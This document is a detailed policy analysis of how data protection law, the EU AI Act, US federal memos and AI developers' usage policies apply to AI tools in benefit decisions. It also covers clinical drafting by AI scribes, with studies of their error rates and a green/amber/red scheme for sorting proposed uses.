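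Under the ICO's draft guidance, a system does not make a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's system accepting or rejecting types of payment card. This fits badly with the history of automated benefits. Michigan's MiDAS also applied a simple preset rule when it recorded fraud because a claimant had not replied within 10 days. The agency would surely be responsible for such a rule, but on the ICO's reading the claimant might lose the specific safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO does treat a system as making a decision if it uses profiling to determine whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay, so the claimant's safeguards would depend largely on how a tribunal classified the software.

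None of this guidance is final. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts must take into account. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not amount to meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations already apply the requirement inconsistently.

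The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The 40-second signature would easily meet this test. In the general test, the word "meaningful" requires the officer to use that opportunity.

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK public sector, notes that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often require human review and transparency even for decisions that fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

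### High-risk by purpose: the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies software mainly by what it is intended to do. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its fifth point covers access to essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists four uses under that point. The first is evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including public health care, on behalf of a public authority. This use extends to granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming the benefit. The other three are credit scoring; pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance; and sorting emergency calls and patients.

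A model that labels a claimant "likely ineligible" is evaluating eligibility, even if an officer makes the final decision. Human review therefore does not take the model out of the high-risk class, though it might take the decision outside Article 22. The insurance entry is narrower and does not mention refusing to pay for a particular treatment, so a private insurer's refusals may fall outside it.

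Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
2. It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
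3. It looks for patterns or departures in earlier decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating a file.

A plain summary of the disability file plausibly meets the fourth condition. The label almost certainly does not, because it proposes an answer to the question the officer must decide. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, and using an applicant's medical records to predict whether they qualify looks like profiling. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, not just call its product an assistant.

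A system that only prepares material for a decision can still influence the outcome. If a summary leaves out a specialist's letter, the officer may refuse a claim she would otherwise have approved. The AI Act's preamble treats a system as having no material influence only if it does not affect the substance of the decision. To meet that standard, a vendor would need evidence that its summaries preserve the facts that matter. The 18% omission rate in the Davis notes suggests this could be hard to show.

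Officers might also paste the file into a general chatbot whose maker never intended it for benefit claims. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties. A benefits agency that adopted the chatbot for eligibility work could therefore be responsible for testing and documenting software it did not build.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An office that gave its officers 40 seconds per file would have trouble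 showing that they could exercise that authority.

These duties are not yet in force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, the duties start in August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 14 unchanged and adds only provisions on product safety to Article 6, so the amending regulation did not weaken either test.

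Until then, organisations that use AI must take steps to help their staff understand it, but the amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The GDPR applies throughout. Officials are still working out which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples for each area, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* stresses that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

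### "Principal basis": US federal agencies

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, the closest equivalent is memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, health and access to government services. A use that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees it.

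The memo also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including deciding on important federal benefits and diagnosing or treating patients. An agency can rebut the presumption if its chief AI officer documents why the output is not a principal basis for the decision in that case.

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and a way for affected people to seek human review or appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. Their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements. The memo is an instruction to agencies, so a claimant who is refused cannot enforce it as she could a statute.

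In our example, the officer read only the label and summary, so the model's output was a principal basis for the refusal. A federal agency would have to treat the tool as high-impact. A state agency would not, because the memo binds only federal agencies. Since states run SNAP and Medicaid, the memo does not cover most of the benefit tools described so far. It also does not cover private hospitals and insurers. Due process and federal rules reserving some benefit decisions for civil servants still apply to state agencies, and medical-device and insurance law cover parts of health care.

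For Social Security disability claims, a state office usually makes the first medical decision on behalf of the federal Social Security Administration. The memo appears to cover software that the federal agency supplies for that work, but not a tool that the state buys for its own Medicaid reviews.

### Changing the label or the time

All four tests would probably cover the original example, assuming that the AI Act's duties had begun and that a federal agency ran the US version. Their results differ when the office removes the label or gives the officer more time. No court has ruled on these exact facts, so the entries below are interpretations of the rules.

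| Version of the case | EU GDPR | UK Act | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and label, signed in 40 seconds | Probably an automated decision | Probably an automated decision | High-risk | High-impact |
| Summary and label, but the officer studies the file | Outside, unless the label still settles nearly every case | Probably outside | High-risk | Presumed high-impact, though the agency could contest it |
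| Summary only, signed in 40 seconds | Arguable | Arguable | Possibly exempt | Probably high-impact |
| Summary only, and the officer studies the file | Outside | Outside | Possibly exempt | Probably not high-impact |

Giving the officer more time matters most under the GDPR and the UK Act, because both depend on what the person did. It does not change the tool's classification under the AI Act, which depends on the tool's purpose. An office that reviews every case properly could therefore still have to meet all the high-risk duties, while an office that uses an exempt tool carelessly might have none of those duties and still breach data protection law.

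Removing the label helps most under the AI Act. It also makes the refusal harder to classify under the GDPR and the UK Act, because the officer, rather than the software, now reaches the conclusion about the claimant, even if her grounds are poor. But she knows only what the model included in its summary. Unlike a doctor checking a scribe's draft, she may never have met the claimant, so she has little chance of noticing an omission. The US memo deals with this case best, because a summary can be the principal basis for a refusal without recommending one.

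Changing the label to "likely eligible" makes little difference. The ICO counts both approving and refusing a benefit as legal effects, and the AI Act covers both granting and withdrawing benefits. Only the UK's separate rules for law enforcement are limited to adverse effects. An EU agency that automated only its approvals would therefore still need to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

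## How to sort a proposed use

A use can fall outside all four legal tests and still be a bad idea. If a state agency's chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she earns too much for food benefits, it hasn't decided a claim, but she may never apply. Whoever approves or refuses a proposed use therefore has to consider more than the law. Seven questions, drawn from several published schemes, cover most of what they need to consider, though none of the schemes lists them in this order.

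1. What exactly will the software do, and what happens next?
2. Does AI belong in this decision at all?
3. Does the law forbid the use or attach conditions to it?
4. What happens if the output is wrong and nobody notices?
5. Can a reviewer verify the output from sources at hand?
6. Does the result help or harm the person, and can anyone undo it?
7. Which colour follows, and on what conditions?

### Describing the use

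The description should cover a use rather than a product, because the same chatbot can polish a letter or rank claimants by suspicion of fraud. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, written for intensive care, makes this point about hospitals. Identical output can be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another, so the framework's tiers depend on the consequences of an error rather than on how advanced the model is.

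The description of a proposed use should follow the process until something happens to the claimant or patient, even if ordinary software carries out the later steps. "An AI assistant for caseworkers" is too vague to sort. A workable description would be "The model reads uploaded pay stubs, works out which are missing and drafts a letter, which a caseworker corrects and sends."

The most useful test of whether AI belongs in a task is in the US Department of Agriculture's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written for the agencies that run SNAP and other food programs. An agency should name the benefit it expects, estimate its size, and compare AI with other technology that could do the job. It should use AI only for work its staff understand well enough to judge, and stop if the benefit doesn't appear. Some proposals fail this test.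 For example, a fixed template and a checklist may handle most letters about missing documents.

Legal checks come early because even accurate software can't be used where the law prohibits it. Besides applying the tests already described, anyone sorting a proposed use should check medical-device law, insurance law, and the US rules that reserve certain benefit decisions for merit staff (civil servants hired under merit rules).

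### Judging what an error would do

To answer the fourth question, the person sorting the use should assume that the reviewer has missed the error and work out who would notice it next. Otherwise, any use with human review looks safe. A clumsy sentence in a letter bothers the reader but does no further harm. A symptom missing from a visit note may go unnoticed until an insurer refuses to cover a scan.

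Whether a reviewer can verify the output depends on what the tool shows her. USDA's framework puts a search tool that sends caseworkers to the right section of the policy manual in its lowest-risk group. A staff chatbot that answers the same question in its own words is two groups higher, because it could lead staff to give out wrong information. With the search tool, the caseworker reads the rule itself. A simple test is to time someone checking the output properly. If that takes as long as doing the task unaided, busy staff will probably stop checking.

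Approvals are usually safer to automate than refusals, but USDA wants a person to take responsibility for granting a benefit that the household would have to repay if it was granted by mistake. In medicine, approvals are often no safer, since a treatment the patient wants can still injure her. It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed, because a hospital can't take back a dose the way an agency can restore a payment a week later.

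The answers determine whether a proposed use is green, amber or red. These colours are only shorthand, and the table shows one reasonable way to set the boundaries between them.

| Colour | When it fits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A person adopts or changes the output, can check it against sources at hand, and could put right a missed error before it did much harm | Ordinary review by someone with the time and authority to change the output |
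| Amber | The output proposes an outcome, or is hard to check, or reaches people unread without any penalty following automatically | Testing on local cases, sources shown beside the output, regular sampling, and someone who can switch the tool off |
| Red | An adverse action or a treatment takes effect without a person having judged the case, or the law reserves the decision for a person | A person decides, or the organisation obtains special authorisation where the law allows it |

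A proposed use should get the colour of its worst answer, because good answers to the other questions don't cancel it out. For example, a system that cuts benefits automatically stays red even if it is right 99% of the time.

### The federal frameworks for benefits

USDA sorts uses into four groups by risk. The highest-risk group contains uses that USDA presumes to affect people's rights or safety, including a tool that recommends an eligibility decision for a caseworker to review. The second group contains uses that may affect them, such as chatbots for staff or the public. The third contains uses that are less risky because a qualified person checks the output, such as rewriting a leaflet in plain language. The lowest-risk group contains "enabling" uses, such as routing calls or turning scanned forms into text.

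Uses in the highest group carry extra duties but are not necessarily banned, so the group includes both amber and red ones. The framework's firmest rule is separate from this grouping and says that AI should not directly deny, reduce or end benefits. The Coalition for Health AI's guides take the same position. A trained person should validate each adverse recommendation, not just check that an overnight batch ran correctly.

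On 29 April 2024, the federal health department, HHS, announced a plan for state and local agencies (HHS, 2024). The plan included processes for appealing denials to human reviewers. HHS also promised in the plan to align its work with M-24-10, the White House memo then in force. Both the plan and the memo carried out Executive Order 14110, as AAMC's *HHS Releases Artificial Intelligence Plan* notes for the HHS plan.

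President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and M-25-21 replaced the memo in April. Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the two documents, but it removed the instruction they were based on. A state should therefore treat them as advice, not as current federal policy. USDA's framework consisted mainly of recommendations and left binding detail to later rules for each program. The laws on merit staff and appeals predate the framework and still apply.

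### Where the clinical schemes disagree

*Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, *Medical Journal of Australia*, 2025) proposes introducing generative AI in five phases, starting with documentation, then hospital operations, safety monitoring, clinical decisions and finally tools that patients use by themselves. A 2026 article in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* instead uses four tiers of potential harm: low, moderate, high and critical. The two schemes rank some common uses differently.

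| Use | *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* | *Medical Journal of Australia* |
|---|---|---|
| Help with billing and coding | Low | Phase 2 |
| Summary of a patient's record | Moderate | Phase 1 |
| Discharge summary | High | Phase 1 |
| Consent form | High | Phase 1 |
| Symptom checker for patients | Moderate | Phase 5 |
| Autonomous prescribing | Critical | Not listed |

The schemes disagree partly because they measure different things. Scott and colleagues order their phases by task difficulty, the effort of introducing the tool and the strength of the evidence, as well as by patient risk. A use in an early phase is therefore ready to try first, but it isn't necessarily harmless. They cite a study in which AI-written discharge summaries were more accurate than junior doctors' in 90% of cases. That result supports trying the tool, but it doesn't measure how much damage the remaining errors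 would do. A wrong dose in a discharge summary goes home with the patient, and her family doctor may have nothing to check it against. Discharge summaries therefore seem to belong in the amber category until a hospital has measured its own error rate.

The Australian ranking is more convincing on symptom checkers because no clinician reviews the tool's answer before the patient acts on it. A patient who gets a wrong answer may stay at home instead of seeking care.

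Experts disagree about the risk of even simple summaries. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, puts case summaries and drafting in its lowest risk tier because they "carry minimal patient safety risk". That is hard to accept for drafting in general, because physicians found serious errors in some of the Davis drafts. Drafts are low-risk only if someone checks them, and anyone who assumes from the start that the check works has skipped the fourth question.

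### What AI developers allow

A hospital or agency that builds on a commercial model must also follow the developer's usage policy. The policy is a condition of service, so a customer that breaks it can lose access to the model, but a patient or claimant can't rely on it as they could on a statute.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, is the most detailed of three current examples. It requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations before anyone acts on them, including those about diagnoses and doses, insurance claims and prior authorization, access to care, and eligibility for public benefits. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, any licence the law requires, and authority to change the recommendation. The organisation must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Internal drafting and summarising are exempt if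 they don't amount to the recommendation.

This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* had applied the high-risk requirements only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so an insurer's back-office tool could arguably have been exempt. The new list explicitly includes coverage decisions.

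OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, insurance and essential government services. The previous version referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's access to services, so it could apply to a letter sent without human review, even if no one would call the letter a decision.

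The policies differ most on automated decisions that favour the applicant or patient. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* covers automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights", which leaves out most approvals. Where the law permits, Anthropic lets software grant a benefit or approve clinician-ordered care without human review, but only if the result is wholly favourable. Approving six home visits when the doctor ordered ten would not qualify. OpenAI makes no exception for favourable outcomes, so an agency that automated its renewals might comply with one developer's terms and break another's.

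OpenAI also doesn't define "human review". The officer who signed a disability refusal after 40 seconds might satisfy OpenAI's wording, but she would find it harder to meet Anthropic's requirement of a meaningful review by a qualified person. Anthropic can agree different terms with some government customers, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, so anyone sorting a proposed use also needs to read their organisation's own contract.

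### A range of uses or a single trigger

The White House memos divide AI into uses that bring a set of duties and uses that don't. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, argue that this on-off design is a mistake. They arrange nine possible uses in unemployment claims by their probable influence on the outcome, from least to most:

1. collecting a claimant's documents into one file
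2. turning scanned documents into text and routing them
3. summarising, translating and finding relevant information in documents
4. checking draft decisions for possible errors
5. grouping cases to set the order in which staff decide them
6. answering claimants' common questions through a chatbot
7. flagging claims as suspected fraud without further investigation
8. reaching a preliminary decision for a person to review
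9. deciding an issue, or the entire claim, without human review.

The draft memo they criticised applied to AI that could "meaningfully influence" a benefit decision, but it did not define where on this range such influence begins. On a broad reading, nearly all nine uses would need an impact assessment, public consultation and a way to opt out. If checking a form for blank answers counted as AI review and many claimants opted out, the agency would have to run two systems and everyone would wait longer.

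Delay is already a serious problem. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. Martin and colleagues also point out that nearly half of SNAP refusals in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice. They want scrutiny to rise with the software's autonomy, much as the *Mathews* test fits procedure to risk. They think public consultation makes sense for automatic claims processing but not for a tool that finds documents. The final memo of March 2024 narrowed its scope but kept the on-off structure, which M-25-21 also has.

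They are right that a document finder shouldn't carry the same duties as a system that refuses claims. But a tool's influence depends on more than the type of task. Translation is only third on their list, yet a mistranslated deadline can cause a family to lose its benefits. USDA presumes that translating vital documents with AI affects people's rights unless a human translator validates the result.

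Under a graded scheme, a use can also drift upward without anyone noticing, a weakness that an on-off trigger partly avoids. A summary tool might start by listing a claimant's documents. An update puts contradictions at the top, a later one adds a note on the "strength of evidence", and eventually the note gives a likely outcome. Each change seems to need only slightly more scrutiny than the last, so no one has to say that the tool now recommends decisions. A trigger requires a named official to make that judgment.

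Triggers don't stop every kind of drift. Staff can come to rely on a summary even when it hasn't changed, and a trigger that imposes heavy duties gives an agency a reason to describe its tool as only assisting staff.

A graded scheme with two fixed lines is probably better. A use crosses the first line when its output first proposes an outcome for a particular person, and the second when an outcome can take effect before anyone has judged the case. Crossing either line should stop the rollout until someone has sorted the use again. To detect changes in how people use an unchanged tool, Scott and colleagues suggest monitoring how often each clinician accepts or edits its output. A doctor who never edits the tool's discharge summaries, for example, may have stopped reading them.

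### Two uses that grow

Both of the following uses begin as green drafts and end as red automated actions.

| Version | Colour |
|---|---|
| A model drafts a letter asking for a missing document, and a caseworker checks it against the file | Green |
| The letter goes out unread | Amber |
| The case also closes automatically if no document arrives | Red |
| A model lists a patient's medicines for a doctor who has the records open | Green |
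| The model suggests a new dose | Amber |
| The model places the order | Red |

Suppose an agency sends 10,000 letters a month asking for missing documents, and 2% of the drafts ask for something the household has already supplied. If caseworkers catch three-quarters of those 200 mistakes, 50 wrong letters go out. If nobody reads the drafts, all 200 go out. The wrong letters waste people's time and worry them, but they keep their place in the queue and can phone to sort it out. The use can stay amber if the agency checks a sample of the letters, prints a working phone number on them and takes no action against a household until a caseworker has looked at the case. Under OpenAI's wider wording, a person might still need to review each letter.

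Now the agency adds a timer that closes unresolved cases after the deadline. If half of the 200 households don't resolve the mistake in time, 100 lose food benefits because of the agency's error. The letter and its error rate are the same, but a household that doesn't respond now loses its benefits. This is a procedural denial, which refuses benefits over paperwork without settling whether the household qualifies. USDA's rules on explaining adverse actions cover these denials.

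The timer might be overlooked because it is ordinary software. USDA's framework excludes programs that only follow human-written rules, although it encourages agencies to apply the same principles to them. Anthropic likewise exempts fixed rules when the model exercises no judgment about the individual. Someone who reviewed the letter and the timer separately could therefore approve both. Holding back cases with unprocessed documents, as most states do in Medicaid renewals, would protect a household whose pay stub is waiting in the system, but not one that was asked for the wrong document. A caseworker has to check the request and the file before closing the case for the use to return to amber.

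In the medication example, the doctor can check each medicine the model lists against the patient's prescription record in a minute or two. If the model had compiled the list from years of scattered notes, she couldn't check it so easily, and the summary would already be rated amber.

Suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and the model suggests halving the dose of a blood thinner. The doctor still reads everything before it takes effect, but besides comparing the output with the record, she now has to judge whether half the dose is right. A mistake could cause a clot or a bleed. The *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* tiers rate personalised treatment recommendations as high-risk, and Scott and colleagues would want pragmatic clinical trials of tools that guide treatment. The hospital should also return to the second question, because a tested dosing calculator might work better here than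 a language model.

If the model then sends the order to the pharmacy by itself, the use becomes red. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both prohibit this without human review, and the BMJ article strongly discourages autonomous prescribing without extensive regulatory approval and safety trials. The hospital could instead have the model prepare the order and wait for the doctor's signature. This use is amber as long as she checks the dose before signing, but it becomes red if she starts approving orders without checking them.

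## Drafts for clinicians: notes, messages and summaries

Clinicians commonly use generative AI for five kinds of draft, some much easier to check than others. A doctor can check a visit note against their own memory of the visit, but a doctor reading a summary of ten years of records may never have met the patient.

| Draft | What the model works from | Who checks it, and against what | Typical error |
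|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | A recording of the visit, sometimes with the patient's record | The doctor who was there, mostly from memory | A missing detail, or an examination that never happened |
| Reply to a patient's message | The message and parts of the record | The clinician who answers, against the record | Misjudged urgency |
| Discharge or chart summary | Notes, results and prescriptions in the record | The treating doctor, against the record | A missing or distorted fact |
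| Plain-language rewrite | A finished note or set of instructions | The clinician who wrote it, against the original | Added speculation |
| Appeal to an insurer | The refusal, the record and the insurer's rules | A clinician or billing specialist, against those documents | A claim the record doesn't support |

### What the scribe trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the first randomised trial of ambient scribes. The trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes, for two months from November 2024. Physicians given Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the figures reflect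 what a hospital gains by offering the tool, and regular users may save more.

Physicians' task load also fell, by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla on a scale of 0 to 400, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Burnout scores improved too. These were secondary outcomes, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm them. Physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

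The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave a scribe made by Abridge to all 66 participating clinicians in three randomly ordered waves, using those still waiting as the comparison group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), a set of slides on the trial, reports a saving of 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day after removing extreme values. Work outside clinic hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points, on what the slides describe as a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which did not meet the trial's threshold for significance.

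A July 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, lists a third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two AI scribes in turn and both burnout and time spent on notes fell. The study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions was larger but not randomised. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that the 1,809 clinicians in that study who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours.

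Clinicians often feel that they save more time than the records software measures. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, yet most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic. Burnout didn't change significantly. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compared 263 clinicians before and after they got a scribe and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but it had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall the scribe caused. Even in the randomised trials, clinicians knew whether they had a scribe when they answered the surveys. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on burnout as limited and the evidence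 on time as low-certainty.

AI scribes may help clinicians more by freeing their attention than by saving time. In interviews after the trial, ten of the Wisconsin clinicians described focusing more on the patient and feeling less stress. The value of an AI scribe also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in an emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

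The time savings are so small that careful checking could use them up. The typical Wisconsin clinician saw 50 patients a week, so at ten patients a day, saving 20 minutes a day comes to two minutes per patient. That figure already accounts for the time clinicians spent checking, so if some of them barely read their drafts, part of the saving came from skipping the review.

### How often scribes get the note wrong

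*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, gives the most detailed recent count of errors in AI-drafted notes. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. They used an AI model to search the notes for possible errors, then two models from different developers to try to refute each important one, with a third to settle disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

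Many of the errors concerned medicines and allergies, or were invented patient identities. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still described the rash under physical examination. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes were faulty.

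The error rate also depends on how strict the standard is. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model more lenient instructions for accepting an error, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians who checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged the sampled suspected errors that the panel had rejected to be real. The headline figure uses a strict standard, so it probably misses some real errors.

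An error rate in a sales brochure means little unless the vendor explains how it counted errors. A hospital can compare products fairly by running the same recordings through each one and judging all the notes by the same standard.

A vendor's own study, cited by Fox and colleagues, found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). But the clinicians worked from recordings of five standard visits, and a doctor with a full waiting room might write a worse note. The scale is also unreliable. In an earlier study of emergency notes, cited by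 Fox and colleagues, two ratings of the same note hardly agreed.

Buyers may do little to test AI scribes, as Ontario's experience shows. The province approved 20 scribe vendors for its doctors, and all 20 had accuracy problems in tests on two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). Bids could earn 20 of 530 points for accurate notes and 159 for a business presence in Ontario, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

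Will Falk, a health care consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it was already known that scribes from 2024 made things up, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". The products have probably improved since 2024, but those that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 still made such errors. Falk's second point assumes that doctors do review the notes. The auditor wanted the software to make users confirm that they had reviewed each note, and the province's purchasing agency agreed to look into whether vendors could add this feature. A mandatory tick-box would create a record, but a hurried doctor could tick it without reading the note.

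### Why omissions are harder to catch

Some errors in AI drafts are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft from a heart clinic that turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Another draft from the same clinic advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only mentioned having had cancer. The second error is more dangerous because it reads like ordinary medical advice, but the cardiologist can still notice it in the draft and delete it.

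To find an omission, the doctor has to recall the visit and notice what is missing from a note that seems complete. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI models tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide what they left out. By the end of a clinic, the doctor may also have confused one patient's story with another's. When Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate draft notes at Davis, half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, so the physicians may have forgotten some of what the scribe omitted.

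In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues compared notes with verified transcripts, so they did not have to rely on memory. They played eight simulated consultations to seven AI scribes between August 2024 and January 2025, and four doctors rated the severity of each error.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
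| Wrong fact | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Invention | 7.8% | 18.8% |

An invented detail was therefore more likely to be serious than an omission, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of serious errors. The scribes most often left out patients' worries and social circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms patients described. Each scribe also wrote notes of similar length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or 11, so it compressed longer consultations more.

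Omissions made up only 45% of the errors that the Davis physicians reported. The physicians may have missed omissions that a transcript would have revealed, but the two studies also used different tools and definitions. Omissions were 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed under their strict standard. These figures don't show how many omissions doctors miss, but it would be unwise to assume that doctors catch most of them.

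Software that checks notes seems to have a similar limitation. Fox and colleagues report that an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. That test covered only what the summaries stated, so it provides little information about what they left out.

An ambient scribe stays green if the doctor who ran the visit reads the draft soon afterwards, with the transcript available and time to correct it. She should check medicines, allergies, examination findings and the patient's own account first. Reviewing a batch of notes in the evening is much weaker protection. The clinic should also compare a sample of notes with their recordings, because data on edits won't show an omission that everyone missed. It should repeat this comparison after each update. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can change its scribe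 without notice, so the clinic may have to watch for updates itself. The Wisconsin team did this by testing for sudden shifts in its documentation data over rolling two-week periods.

### Replies to patients' messages

At some hospitals, software drafts replies to patients' messages, and clinicians can edit the drafts or write their own. Two studies from 2024 measured the effects of these drafts, using models that developers have since replaced. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% more time reading and no less time replying, and that their replies were 17.9% longer.

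The other study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* by Chen, Guevara and colleagues, asked six cancer specialists to assess GPT-4's answers to simulated patients. In 7.1% of the assessments, the specialist thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in 0.6% that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

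Suppose a patient on chemotherapy writes that she has felt shivery since last night and has a temperature. An AI-drafted reply recommending rest and fluids could keep her at home with a dangerous infection. A clinician who skims the draft for false statements could approve it, because every sentence might be sound advice for someone with a cold.

Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but a hospital should test that on its own messages before relying on it. Better accuracy may do less to reduce reading time, because a careful clinician still has to read the patient's message, the draft and the relevant part of the record. Longer replies also take patients more time to read. Saving time therefore can't be the only reason to use message drafts, but a clinic might reasonably adopt them to make its replies clearer or to spare staff from writing each one from scratch.

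Using AI to draft replies to patients is green if a clinician reads the patient's original message before the draft, has the record open, and can discard the draft as easily as send it. Urgent messages also need a separate route to a person, because even a correct answer can arrive too late. If the clinic sends replies that no clinician has read, the use is at least amber, and it is red if a reply changes a patient's treatment.

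### California's disclaimer law

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, physicians' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. They must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human health care provider. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

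California's law requiring disclaimers from healthcare providers that use generative AI doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). It also doesn't cover a visit note unless the clinic uses AI to communicate the contents to the patient. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, while licensed clinics and facilities face enforcement under the health code.

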